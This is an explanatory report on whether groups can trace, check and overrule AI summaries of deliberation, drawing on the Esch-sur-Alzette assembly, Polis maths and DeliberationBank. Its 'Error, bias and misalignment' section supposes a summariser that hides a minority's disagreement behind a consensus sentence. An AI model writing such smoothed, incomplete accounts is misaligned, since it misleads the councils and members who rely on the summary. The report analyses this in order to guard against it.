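# Can groups understand and overrule what an AI summarised for them? Explainability and steerability in collective deliberation

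## What it means for a group to understand and overrule an AI summary

Deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons before reaching a shared judgement or decision. Public bodies increasingly use language models, AI systems trained on text that can read and write it, to summarise the records of these discussions. Participants may want explainability, which means being able to find out what the summary is based on and how it was produced, and to say why it should stand. They may also want steerability, which means being able to change the summary or the process behind it and see the change take effect.

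Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, name three requirements of deliberation: people give reasons for what they want the group to do, listen to others attentively and respectfully, and reach a shared decision. A citizens' assembly is an attempt to meet all three with ordinary residents. Organisers choose the members by lot to reflect a population, and the members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Chwalisz and colleagues report that over 1,000 citizens' assemblies, citizens' juries and similar forums have been held so far.

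One of them met in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, between March and June 2026. According to *Recommendations & Final Report* (Anton and Thielen, 2026), 10,000 randomly selected residents received an invitation and 551 registered. The organisers drew a panel of about 40 from those who registered, balanced by gender, age, nationality, education, neighbourhood and years lived in the city. Over three sessions on public space, the members produced 91 "guiding ideas", many of which overlapped or repeated one another in different languages. Someone had to sort them before anyone could draft recommendations, and they ended up in four thematic clusters.

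That sorting is the step at issue here. By default it falls to the facilitator, the person who runs the discussion, and the result goes to the commissioner, the public body or organisation that ordered the deliberation. Sorting by hand takes many hours, and Chwalisz and colleagues note that it can still lose nuance and minority views. Large consultations make it harder. In *Democracy's Compression Problem*, an August 2026 essay on the site Reboot Democracy, Beth Simone Noveck, who trains public servants in consultation, uses the term "administrative exhaust" for the surveys, complaints and submissions that governments collect but cannot process. Language models can now do in hours what took teams days or weeks. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that each extra participant adds little cost, but warns that model-written summaries often under-represent minority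 viewpoints.

### Four kinds of AI output

"AI summary" here means any text or picture an AI produces to represent what a group said. Four kinds are in use.

The simplest kind of AI summary is a list of themes. In Esch, a phone on each table ran Dembrane, a platform that transcribed and analysed the conversation. Facilitators could then translate the analysis for the other tables. A group statement goes further by presenting a single text as the group's shared position. The best-known system of this kind, the Habermas Machine, drafts several candidate statements and picks one that it predicts members will endorse.

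On Polis, an open-source platform, participants vote on short statements by other participants, and software draws an opinion map that groups people who voted alike. In *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy*, De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum (2026) compare Polis with tools that map arguments instead of voters. Their own tool, BCause, turns a meeting transcript into a network of claims and counter-claims that people can keep extending online.

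The fourth kind comes from an AI delegate, an agent that takes part in a deliberation for an absent person. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a system in which that person can inspect and correct what the agent said in their name.

These outputs differ in how much interpretation they involve. A transcript involves little, a theme list more, and a group statement a good deal, because writing one means deciding what the group thinks as well as what its members talked about. Members have more to check when an output involves more interpretation. *How Much Can AI Understand?* (2026) treats how much interpretation each feature should do as an open design question.

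### An invented example: the parking summary

Suppose that a 40-member assembly spends a day discussing whether the city should remove parking from its centre. Six members raise the issue of disabled access, pointing out that people who cannot walk far need to park near shops and surgeries. A language model then summarises the transcripts. Its summary includes the sentence "Members broadly favour removing city-centre parking" but does not mention disabled access.

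The sentence may be true, since "broadly favour" is a fair description if the other 34 members all like the plan. Some of the six might also back removal if the city kept reserved bays. But the summary has low coverage, which is the share of the distinct points people raised that appear in it. A city council that read only this sentence would not learn that there was a condition to discuss.

The word "broadly" poses a second difficulty. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, list summarising content and aggregating opinion as separate uses of language models. "Broadly favour" is aggregation because it is a claim about how many people hold a view, and in the example nobody took a vote.

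A real discussion in Esch was much like this one. Members wanted fewer cars in public space but recognised that residents, deliveries and people with reduced mobility still needed access. In this case the caveat was kept, and Anton and Thielen record it among the tensions that the session left unresolved and carried forward to later ones.

### Three things explainability can mean

The first is knowing what a claim is based on. A provenance link connects a claim in a summary to the words or recording behind it, so a member who doubts "broadly favour" can read the original remarks. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, a blueprint for a deliberation system, asks for links that work in both directions, so that members can ask both "why does this clause appear?" and "what did my contribution influence?" The six members need the second question, because the summary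 has no clause about disabled access for them to click on.

Even a careful human record can leave such questions open. Anton and Thielen report 91 guiding ideas from three sessions, but they count 31, 32 and 24 cards for those sessions, a total of 87. Perhaps some cards held two ideas. A link from each idea to its card would let readers check.

Knowing how the output was made is a separate matter, which covers the choice of model, its instructions, the material that went in, and any editing by people afterwards. The Esch report is fairly open about this. It names Dembrane for transcription and for the analysis of residents' input, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for structuring documents and help with drafting, and DeepL for translation. De Liddo and colleagues found a demand for this openness in five workshops with 35 people from NGOs, advocacy groups and civic organisations, where clarity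 about process and outcome was one of four recurring struggles. A list of tools meets only part of that demand, since the six members cannot learn from it why their point dropped out.

The third meaning, being able to give reasons for the output, is the closest to deliberation. Links to every remark in favour of removing parking would prove that people favoured it, but a disabled resident would not learn from them why the city should go ahead or what the assembly thought about her access. Conversely, a member might argue very well for removal without knowing that the summary omits what six colleagues said. A summary can therefore do well on one of the three meanings and badly on the others, so a commissioner who promises an "explainable" summary should specify which meaning they intend.

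### A scale of steerability

Steerability comes in degrees. The table orders them by how much members can change.

| Degree | What members can do | In the parking example |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | React to the summary, while someone else decides whether to change it | The six write that disabled access is missing |
| Correct one's own entry | Fix what the record attributes to oneself | One of the six repairs a garbled remark in the transcript |
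| Amend the text | Change wording that stands for the whole group | Members add "provided that disabled drivers keep reserved bays" |
| Replace the text | Discard the AI's version and adopt another | The assembly writes its own paragraph |
| Refuse AI | Decide that no AI will summarise the discussion | Members and facilitators sort the notes by hand |

Members override an AI summary when they replace, amend or discard it through a binding act. A comment does not count as an override, however many people sign it. A member who corrects their own entry changes only that entry, and the summary's sentence about what "members" favour can stay the same.

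The citizens' assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette provides real examples of amendment and refusal, the middle and far end of the scale. DemocracyNext's *Lessons from Esch-sur-Alzette's first tech-supported, multilingual citizens' assembly* (2026) reports that members and facilitators checked the AI's analysis together at the end of each small-group discussion and used a "verify" feature to correct the platform's mistakes, so amendment took place within each small group. Members could also pause the recording to keep a remark out of the transcript, which is a small and temporary form of refusal, though this also left the remark out of the analysis. DemocracyNext helped design the assembly, so its account is not an independent evaluation, but it does show that members of a working assembly can edit AI output on the day.

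Zaghouani's blueprint combines several degrees of control. Any participant may flag a clause as misrepresenting their contribution. The baseline is three challenges per round, and people from under-represented groups get more. Humans must then explicitly ratify the final text, with a right of veto. Chwalisz and colleagues favour a simpler arrangement, in which the AI drafts a summary and members question it, revise it and make it their own. Each step up the scale takes more of the members' time, so deciding how much work to give the AI also affects how much control members have.

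A group needs both explainability and steerability to correct a summary. Members who cannot see that it omits disabled access will not use their right to amend it. If the six who raised the point can trace how it disappeared but nobody may change the text, the council still receives the same sentence.

### Why a group differs from a single user

Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a letter can judge and correct the summary without anyone else's agreement. *Better Together?* (2024), an interview study with eight focus groups and twelve individuals about AI in public institutions, observes that research on explainable AI often focuses on individual users like this and that group settings are underexplored.

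Members of a group can disagree about whether a summary contains an error at all. One of the 34 might find "broadly favour" accurate and think that a sentence on disabled access would give a side issue the same weight as the main finding. One of the six might think the same words leave out the most important point of the day. Both have read the transcript correctly, but they disagree about how a summary should represent a minority, and further checking against the recording will not settle that.

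Letting members correct their own remarks does not solve the problem either, because a phrase such as "members broadly favour" is not any one member's remark. Anyone who changes it changes what the text attributes to 39 other people, so the group needs a procedure for deciding. The obvious candidate is a simple majority vote, but in the parking example that would let 34 people rule that the omission is not an error.

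People who run deliberations often promise human oversight without specifying who will exercise it. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) describes a platform whose operators require "a human in the loop" for most AI interventions in live discussion. That human could be a group member, a facilitator or an employee of the platform. The operators regard experiments in analysing outcomes with AI as relatively safe, but the parking sentence is a product of such analysis.

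In Esch, members helped to correct the analysis at their own tables. Anton and Thielen state that the facilitation team also reviewed and validated all AI-assisted output. This review is useful because trained facilitators who were in the room will catch many mistakes. But a facilitator approves a summary based on their own judgement of what mattered, and the six may judge differently.

The commissioner's influence was more limited. City officials reviewed the draft recommendations for feasibility, but Anton and Thielen state explicitly that this feedback was not a veto. Members revised the drafts where they saw fit and then adopted them by consent voting. A member could register a minor concern, which went on record, or a serious objection, which put adoption in doubt. Under this rule, the six could at least have had their reservation recorded. But the votes were on the recommendations,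 so a misleading AI summary earlier in the process could still have influenced which drafts came to a vote.

### Five proposed standards

Noveck argues that condensing is never neutral, because it determines what an institution learns. *Democracy's Compression Problem* therefore proposes five standards for governments that use AI to help them listen. Fidelity means that a summary matches what people said. Plurality means that it preserves differing views and disagreements. Traceability means that a reader can trace the summary back to its evidence. Contestability means that the people whose views it represents can challenge it. The fifth standard is a link to decisions, which means that what a government hears should bear clearly on choices that matter.

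The parking sentence might pass on fidelity, if most members did favour removal, but it fails on plurality. "Most members favoured removal; six raised disabled access" would do better on both, with a few more words. Traceability corresponds to the first meaning of explainability, which is knowing what a claim rests on. None of the five concerns whether members can give reasons for the text, although reason-giving is the first thing Chwalisz and colleagues require of deliberation.

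Contestability is the loosest of the standards. A binding vote to reject the summary would satisfy it, but arguably so would a comment box. A commissioner who adopts the word "contestability" therefore still has to decide whether the group can reject the summary or only comment on it. Zaghouani's demand for ratification with a veto is much stricter.

The fifth standard concerns what happens after the summary is written. Eric Gordon has spent nearly two decades designing public meetings with local governments in the United States. In *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust* (2026), he reports that officials are not inclined to act on the views they gather. He sees political power in holding a meeting but very little in analysing the data. Members of the Esch assembly had the same worry and repeatedly asked for participation that was "meaningful, not symbolic". A firm link to decisions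 would address this worry, but it would also make the other four standards more urgent. The missing point about disabled access does little harm if nobody at city hall reads the parking summary, but disabled drivers may lose their bays if the council bases its vote on it.

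## How AI summaries of group discussion go wrong

In the parking example, six people raised disabled access, but the summary left it out. The point could have been lost at any of several stages. Software turns speech into text, then a model splits the text into separate points, groups similar points into themes, and writes up the themes as prose. Online consultations skip the first stage because people type their answers, and some systems do the rest in a single step. Where the stages are separate, each uses only the output of the one before it, so a point lost early rarely comes back.

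### From recording to finished text

Transcription software can mistake one sentence for another, such as "we can't lose the bays" for "we can lose the bays", which sound almost alike in a noisy hall. The language someone speaks can also affect how faithfully they are summarised, even from a written record. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025), five models wrote English summaries of 50 European Parliament debates. The summaries represented speakers of less widely used languages less faithfully than English speakers. The gap remained when the models worked from the official English translations, perhaps because the translators had worked through an intermediate language and lost information. The software that scored the summaries also handles these languages less well, which may account for part of the gap.

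The next stage, splitting, can break a remark in the wrong place. If a model records only the first half of "I'd back it if disabled drivers keep their bays", conditional support becomes unconditional. Models can also miss what a speaker implies. In *Human-AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis* (2026), three researchers reviewed an AI's codes, which are short labels for passages of text. All three found the AI's structure helpful at first. One then observed that the codes "lacked emotional nuance", and another that the AI had caught literal meanings but missed implicit ones.

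Grouping can also merge points that are similar but not the same. A model might file disabled access and complaints from delivery drivers together under "access to shops", and the label would no longer mention disability. The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) compared the themes that people and such a tool found separately in the same 9,100 consultation responses. The tool found 124 of the 165 themes on the human lists, or 75%, but only 57% on the worst of the 11 questions. Half of the themes it produced matched nothing on the human lists. Some of those may be real themes that the analysts missed or thought minor, and others may be inventions, but the test did not separate them. In live consultations, reviewers sometimes had to split one of the tool's themes into two.

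At the writing stage, a model can add a claim that nobody made, such as "members agreed that buses could replace most car trips". It can also attribute a real claim to the wrong person, and common automatic scores are poor at detecting this error. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an invented debate in which John wants to spend more on doughnuts and Paul calls that a waste of money. On BERTScore, a standard measure of similarity in meaning, a summary that swapped their opinions scored 0.72, higher than a legitimate paraphrase at 0.62. When the researchers compared the texts speaker by speaker, the swapped version fell to 0.50, below the paraphrase at 0.56.

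Wording can slant a summary without making it false. *DOCKET* (2026) compared comments on proposed US regulations written by people with comments written by models. Claims about procedure made up 60% of the models' claims and 16% of the human ones, while claims from personal experience were almost absent from the models' comments, at 0.8%. Writing comments is a different task from summarising them, but a summary with the same leaning would keep a legal objection to the parking plan and drop the account of someone who could no longer reach her doctor.

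### What a member could see

Some of these failures leave signs in the finished text. For the table, we assume a careful reader who attended the assembly but cannot see the transcript.

| Failure | In the parking example | Visible in the finished text? |
|---|---|---|
| Misheard speech | "Can't lose the bays" becomes "can lose the bays" | Only to someone who recognises the remark |
| Merged positions | Conditional support becomes support | To those who set the condition, if they look for it |
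| Invented claim | "Members agreed that buses could replace most car trips" | Sometimes, but a member cannot know what every other table said |
| Lost minority point | No mention of disabled access | To the six who raised it |
| Slanted wording | "A few members complained about access" | The word "complained" is visible; a wrong sense of the numbers may not be |
| Unequal treatment across many speakers | People who spoke mid-session get less space | No |

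A council officer who was not in the room can see even less than the members. Unlike the others, the last row describes a pattern, which no one can detect from a single summary. Researchers have to compare many summaries with their sources to find it.

### DeliberationBank

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, made such a comparison with a dataset they call DeliberationBank. They wrote ten questions on public issues. Five had two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and five were open, such as how to change the tipping system. For each question, 300 people in the United States gave an opinion in their own words, for a total of 3,000 opinions. Five models then wrote 750 summaries of sets of these opinions.

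A separate group of 4,500 people judged the summaries, six people to each one. Every judge first wrote an opinion on the question, then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on four measures and compared it with a second summary. The measures were:

- Representativeness: how far the summary reflects the judge's own perspective.
- Informativeness: how much useful information it provides.
- Neutrality: whether it presents a balanced view of the issue.
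- Policy approval: whether the judge would approve of policymakers using it to make decisions.

The judges had not contributed to the summaries they rated, so their scores measure how well a summary of other people's opinions covers a newcomer's view. Asking the original contributors whether the summary represented them fairly would have been a more direct test.

Because human judges are expensive, developers often ask another language model to grade summaries. Zhu and colleagues gave general-purpose models the same task as the human judges and found that the two sets of ratings were only weakly correlated. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, the correlation never exceeded 0.4 on any measure. They then trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, on 3,600 of the human judgements and tested it on the other 900. Its average correlation with people was about 0.48,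 against about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. Even so, a correlation of 0.48 accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in human ratings.

DeliberationJudge then scored summaries by 18 models. The models' average scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores rose as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off.

### Minority views and speaking order

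Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked contributors whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. They counted those who said yes as the minority. Every model's summaries represented the minority less well than everyone else. The gap reached 0.08 on a question about tariffs and was about 0.02 on a question about how AI had changed people's lives. A second test covered all ten questions and used software to pick out unusual opinions. The average gap for these opinions was 0.036, compared with 0.001 for opinions picked at random.

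The gap is consistent but fairly small on average. Some gap is probably unavoidable, since a summary that gives each view space in proportion to its support will say less about rare ones. DeliberationJudge also produced all of these scores, and it may be worse at recognising unusual opinions that a summary does include. But a small average gap can hide a serious omission. The six members in the parking example care whether disabled access appears at all, and a summary could omit it while covering most other minority points well.

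The evidence is mixed on whether the order of contributions affects how well a summary represents them. Zhu and colleagues gave two models up to 1,000 comments and found no clear effect, as representativeness neither rose nor fell steadily with a comment's position. They nonetheless warn in their abstract that models may favour opinions according to their place in the input. Cunningham and colleagues did find order effects in parliamentary debates. Two Claude models represented early speakers best, while two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, favoured the last speakers and entirely left out many people in the middle. GPT-5 showed the weakest effect.

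The difference may come from the kind of material being summarised. In a pile of 1,000 short comments, many people make the same point, so if a model skips one comment, its summary can probably still draw on a similar one. The points in a long debate speech are less likely to appear elsewhere, and Cunningham and colleagues also checked whether each speaker's argument appeared under that speaker's name. A citizens' assembly lies between the two. Its members repeat one another, but a condition that only one table discussed may appear in only one part of the transcript.

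Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers had no significant effect on the order bias. A different procedure reduced it in all five models. The models summarised each speech separately, combined the results by type (issues, positions, arguments and proposals), and then wrote the final text. This did not remove the language penalty or the differences between parties. Speakers from left-of-centre parties fared better overall, mostly because the summaries included more of what they said; misrepresentation played a smaller part.

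### Have newer models closed the gaps?

The measurements give only a partial answer, because both studies used models from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5's weak order effect suggests that the effect may shrink as models improve. The minority gap seems less likely to shrink, since it ranged only from 0.031 to 0.040 across models in the ten-question test. Choosing a better summariser from that group would have made little difference to people with unusual views.

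A good method may still work more reliably with better models. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes a technique in which a model counts how often each opinion occurs before it writes anything. With larger models, this can improve coverage of minority opinions, but smaller models often do the counting poorly. None of these results show how a model released in 2026 would perform, so a commissioner would be sensible to run a new test on their own material.

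### What an outsider misses

Even a model that treats every speaker equally may lack context that the group shares. Suppose someone at the parking assembly says, "We all remember the market square." Everyone at the table recalls that the council promised to keep disabled bays there and then removed them. A model given only the transcript doesn't have that history, so its summary may miss what the remark means.

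For *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration*, Cho, Zachry and McDonald (2025) interviewed 14 Wikipedia editors. Each editor read a real discussion while thinking aloud, wrote a summary of it, and then reviewed an AI summary of the same discussion. From the interviews, the researchers identified 13 elements that mattered for understanding a dispute, including usernames, judgements of sources, editors' behaviour and rule violations. The editors said that the AI summaries often missed the elements specific to their community.

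*How Much Can AI Understand?* (August 2026), by the same researchers, combines the interviews with a second study, in which Wikipedia editors used a prototype reading tool with AI features. It proposes a conceptual model of how people make sense of discussions in groups with a shared history. In this model, people use six kinds of information. The arguments, the community norms and the people involved appear in the discussion itself. The background to those norms and the background to those people are found elsewhere in the community, in past disputes and working relationships. Knowledge of the topic comes from outside the community.

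A system that lacks this background may give weight to whatever is easiest to interpret, so a clear but trivial remark could displace an important one that only insiders understand. It could also create a false consensus by leaving out disagreements it fails to recognise. The paper presents these as risks and does not measure how often they occur. Shared history is also unusually easy to find on Wikipedia, which has written rules and public records of what each editor has done. Members of a citizens' assembly usually start as strangers, though they may bring local memories and will have a history of their own after several sessions.

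### How human note-takers compare

People also miss points and disagree about what a remark means. For *Consult Evaluation* (2025), by the UK government's Incubator for AI, 125 reviewers checked the themes an AI tool had assigned to responses to a consultation on disability benefits. When two reviewers checked the same response, they settled on identical themes in 65% of cases. A single reviewer left the tool's themes unchanged in 73% of cases.

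The tool's labels matched reviewers' labels more often than reviewers' labels matched each other, but the study design favoured the tool. Reviewers saw the tool's answer first and spent a median of 19 seconds on each response. A reviewer's labels could differ from the tool's only where that reviewer made edits, while two reviewers' labels could differ where either of them did. Still, if the tool had made many obvious mistakes, both reviewers would have corrected them in the same way and agreed with each other more. This suggests that the tool sorts responses about as well as a person does. Reviewers mostly corrected omissions, adding 19,047 theme labels and removing 6,498.

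There is no comparable human baseline for finding the themes in the first place. The Department for Transport looked for studies in which separate human teams listed the themes in the same responses, and found none. So its tool's score of 75% may be worse than a second team of analysts would achieve, or about the same.

Comparisons of finished prose are even less rigorous. Cambridge City Council's *Harnessing the power of AI to transform planning consultations* (2025) reports that a project team saw no noticeable difference between AI summaries of 320 planning submissions and the summaries that planners had spent over 18 hours writing. That is encouraging about general quality, but an overall impression is a weak test of whether a summary omits a minority point. DeliberationBank contains only model-written summaries, so we cannot tell from it whether a human facilitator would have served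 the minority better.

### Error, bias and misalignment

An error is a mismatch between a summary and what people said. If the transcript has "can" where a member said "can't", someone can listen to the recording and correct it. Bias is a tendency to treat some people or views worse than others across many summaries. A tool can be biased without making errors. It could produce 50 accurate summaries in which each omission can be justified on its own, yet leave out disabled people's concerns far more often than shopkeepers'.

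Misalignment means the tool pursues a different aim from the group's. Suppose the parking assembly wants its disagreement on record, so that the council has to face the choice between fewer cars and easier access, but the tool has instructions to find common ground. It writes, "Members want a city centre with less parking and good access for everyone." All 40 members could accept this sentence, and it covers the point about access. But it leaves out that 34 members would remove the parking now and six would do so only if the reserved bays stayed.

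Checking the sentence against the transcript would not reveal a false claim, and a more capable model might only word it more smoothly. Satisfaction scores could also mislead, because users may prefer agreement to productive disagreement, as Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) point out in *Position*.

The summary may have originally left out disabled access because the software mistranscribed the six members, because the model regularly drops points that few people raise, or because its instructions favoured agreement. Restoring the missing sentence would repair this summary in every case. But if the instructions were to blame, the tool would also play down the next disagreement, and would keep doing so until someone changed the instructions.

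## Tracing a summary back to what people said

A member who doubts a sentence in a summary can check it against the transcripts, but those of a day-long assembly can run to hundreds of pages. Provenance links from the summary to the transcripts make the relevant passages faster to find.

### How a provenance link works

Software can make these links in three steps. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) tried this on medical notes with GPT-4, then a leading language model. They prompted the model to summarise a note, then to split the summary into the smallest possible claims, and then to match each claim with a passage in the note, using a separate prompt for each step. The reader sees the summary and the note side by side, and moving the cursor over a claim highlights the matching passage.

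In the parking example, the sentence "Members broadly favour removing city-centre parking" might link to remarks such as "I'd happily see the cars gone". If there is a recording and the software has stored a time for each remark, readers can also click to hear the audio. This helps when the software has transcribed "can't lose the bays" as "can lose the bays", because the transcript would seem to confirm the mistake and readers would need the recording to catch it.

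The match itself can be wrong. In this design the model looks for passages after it has written the summary, so a link shows a passage the model later judged to correspond, not necessarily one it drew on while writing. Kambhamettu and colleagues had medical experts check 159 links from ten notes. The experts found 129 fully correct (81%), 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong. One of the slightly-off links joined "sore throat and cough" to "rhinopharyngitis", which often but not always causes both. Most of the wrong links came from invented claims in the summary, which had no right passage to find. Others led to only part of the relevant text.

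Partial matches are a particular risk in deliberation. If a link showed "I'd back it" but left out the condition about disabled bays, it would mislead the reader even though the quotation was real. Some claims also need a count as evidence, since no single quotation can show that members "broadly" favour something.

### Testing whether links help

Kambhamettu and colleagues then tested the links with 21 people, one of whom did not finish. Each person answered four questions about notes whose summaries contained real GPT-4 errors and four about notes whose summaries experts had checked. They had links for half of the questions. Each question had five options, any number of which could be right, so a random guess would succeed about 3% of the time.

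With the flawed summaries, people answered correctly 70% of the time with links (about 28 of 40 answers) and 12.5% without (5 of 40). They were also faster with links, averaging 1.8 minutes instead of 2.9. With the checked summaries, the scores were 90% with links and 75% without, a gap that could be due to chance. People were no more confident in their answers with links, even though they were right far more often.

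The effect is large, but the conditions favoured it. The researchers wrote questions about the specific points where the summary and the note disagreed, and a typical note was only about 300 words long. An assembly member has a far longer source to check and is not told which sentence to doubt.

A later test used material closer to public deliberation. For *From Knowledge Graphs to Civic Sensemaking*, a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, Garetto built an interactive map of a debate from BCause, the argument-mapping tool by De Liddo and colleagues. A button on the map takes the reader to the original contribution. Ten people attempted 13 tasks each and fully completed 125 of the 130. The hardest task was finding an item from the platform's ordinary report on the map, where half of the participants made errors and four needed hints. With ten people and no comparison group, the test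 cannot show whether the map improved anyone's understanding, but it suggests that people struggle to move between two views of a debate on their own.

### How Polis draws an opinion map

An opinion map is calculated from votes, so tracing it back means following the arithmetic. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) sets out the steps. The software starts with a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It records "agree" as +1, "disagree" as −1 and "pass" as 0. Few people vote on everything, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. If eight people agreed and two disagreed, everyone else gets +0.6. The software leaves out people who cast fewer than seven votes.

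A table with 128 statements has 128 dimensions, too many to plot. Polis uses a standard technique, principal component analysis, to find the two directions along which participants differ most, and plots everyone on those. People who voted on few statements have rows filled mostly with averages, which would pull them towards the centre. To correct for this, Polis multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that person voted on. Someone who voted on 32 of 128 statements is moved twice as far from the centre, since √(128/32) = 2.

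The software then sorts the points into groups with k-means clustering, which keeps each point as close as possible to the average position of its group. It tries two to five groups and looks for the number that makes them tightest and best separated. The map switches to a new number only after it gives the best result four times in a row, so that the groupings don't keep jumping as votes come in.

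Finally, Polis scores each statement for consensus across the groups:

consensus = the product, over all groups, of (agree votes in the group + 1) ÷ (all votes in the group + 2)

The added 1 and 2 give a group with no votes a neutral score of one half. The formula multiplies the groups' scores, so one small group can keep a statement's consensus score low by uniting against it, as the Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains. The project, the nonprofit behind Polis, intends the formula to prevent a tyranny of the majority.

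Suppose all 40 members of the parking assembly vote on two statements. The first is to remove all the parking, which the 34 support and the six oppose. The second is to remove the parking but keep reserved bays, which 27 of the 34 and all of the six support. The table gives the consensus scores for two ways of grouping the members. In the second grouping, members differ more over another issue, such as bus fares, so the map splits them into two groups of 20, each with three of the six.

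| Statement | Members who agree | Score if the six form their own group | Score if each group of 20 contains three of the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the parking | 34 of 40 | 35/36 × 1/8 = 0.12 | 18/22 × 18/22 = 0.67 |
| Remove it but keep reserved bays | 33 of 40 | 28/36 × 7/8 = 0.68 | 18/22 × 17/22 = 0.63 |

The compromise wins easily when the six have their own group, but plain removal wins when the map divides them, even though nobody has changed a vote on either statement. Protection for minorities therefore depends on the software recognising them as a group. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* page acknowledges that there is no one right way to detect such groups.

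### What a member can check on the map

A member can click on a group to see which statements set it apart and how people voted on them. If the organisers publish the data, anyone can recount the votes.

The groups are much harder to verify. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations and could not reproduce the reported groups from the exported data. Polis redraws its map as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous version, and the export keeps only the last version. Gelauff also recalculated the number of groups directly from the final votes, and the result matched the reported number in 70 of the 112 conversations where the comparison was possible. Most of the mismatches gave more groups than Polis had reported. Neither number is necessarily better, but a council should be careful about announcing that residents fall into "two camps", because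 the grouping method always produces at least two groups.

Much of the map may also rest on votes that participants did not cast. In conversations that kept admitting new statements, the median participant voted on about 15% of the statements available to them, and the software filled in the rest. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, objects that filling in votes attributes attitudes to people who never agreed to them. Grossi also points out that k-means can place someone in a group whose average position is far from their own. A member looking up her place on the map would find it hard to tell how much of it came from her own votes.

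Some methods choose representative statements without dividing people into groups. Grossi describes one that picks a fixed number of statements so that as many people as possible approve of at least one. Suppose it can pick two. The 34 approve of both "remove the parking" and "plant more trees", while the six approve only of "keep the reserved bays". Choosing the two most popular statements would leave the six without one they support. This method would choose one popular statement and the one about the bays, so that all 40 members support at least one. There is some evidence that people notice such differences. Gelauff cites a randomised trial from 2024 in which participants felt better represented by a summary from computational social choice, the field this method comes from, than by one from Polis.

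### When a language model writes the report

Organisers increasingly use language models to explain opinion maps, which are hard to interpret on their own. Tech Brew (2025) reports that Bowling Green, Kentucky, asked residents about the city's next 25 years and received nearly 4,000 responses and over a million votes in a month. The city used Sensemaker, a toolkit from Google's Jigsaw division, to make sense of them.

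According to Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation* for version 1.0.0, the model identifies topics and assigns each statement to one or more of them. For the passages on common ground and differences of opinion, the tools select statements from each topic by vote counts alone, and the model then summarises them. Citations let a reader see the original statements and their votes. The model lists the themes under each topic using the text of the statements and ignoring the votes, so a prominent theme is not necessarily a popular one.

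Sensemaker leaves statements with fewer than 20 votes out of the common-ground and disagreement passages, so that two votes in favour aren't mistaken for broad support. This threshold makes sense in Bowling Green, where the average statement drew more than 250 votes. In a 40-member assembly, it would exclude any statement that fewer than half the members had voted on.

Jigsaw's main reliability figure is that repeated runs put comments into the same topics about 90% of the time. This measures consistency and is weak evidence of accuracy, since a tool that filed disabled access under "shopping" on every run would score 100%. Jigsaw also checked the summaries for invented content, both by hand and with other models, but the documentation gives no error rate. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* reports that 83% of local residents surveyed expected the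 AI-generated report to lead to a better plan. This measures public confidence, which could be high even if the report had missed some residents' concerns.

Talk to the City, an open-source tool from the AI Objectives Institute, uses a language model to extract claims from what people said and group them by topic. Readers of its reports can open the original quotations behind each claim.

Grossi is wary of using language models for such work at all. In practice, nobody can repeat the computation that leads a model to a particular sentence, and Grossi argues that it therefore cannot be justified to the people it affects. For high-stakes decisions, Grossi would prefer a simpler algorithm, even if it worked somewhat less well.

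The contrast is less sharp than it looks. Gelauff could not reproduce the groups from Polis either, though in that case the obstacle is missing records, which a platform could start to keep. Readers can also check a sentence against its quotation without knowing how the model produced it. But they cannot learn from the quotation why the model chose that sentence and left out another, and Grossi's objection is strongest on this point.

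### Dembrane's trees of arguments

Another approach is to show every argument and let people explore them. Chwalisz and colleagues describe a research preview from Dembrane, whose platform transcribed the assembly in Esch and whose chief executive co-wrote the paper. The software turns each argument into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then links the arguments in a minimal spanning tree, the network that joins every point with the shortest total length of links and no loops. A tree of the 91 guiding ideas from Esch would have 90 links.

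According to Chwalisz and colleagues, arguments that combine several topics become central, while more unusual ones end up at the edges. Disabled access might sit at the end of a branch, next to remarks about getting to the shops. A list of themes could leave it out, but the tree includes every argument the software extracted.

The tree shows similarity, not agreement. "Keep the reserved bays" and "scrap the reserved bays" may well appear next to each other, because they concern the same thing. Readers may also assume that an opinion at the edge matters less. Experts who reviewed Garetto's map similarly worried that visual cues such as the size of a point could steer attention or look like a judgement of importance.

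### Support and coverage

Links are good for checking how much of a summary has a basis in the record. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) uses two measures for this. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. For a summary of a deliberation, citation recall can be called support, because "recall" could wrongly suggest that leaving something out of the summary lowers the score.

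Suppose the parking summary makes ten claims and nine have sound quotations behind them. Its support is 9/10, or 90%. The members raised twelve distinct points during the day, and the summary includes seven of them, so its coverage is 7/12, or 58%. Disabled access is one of the five missing points. Deleting the unsupported claim would raise support to 100%, but disabled access would still be missing.

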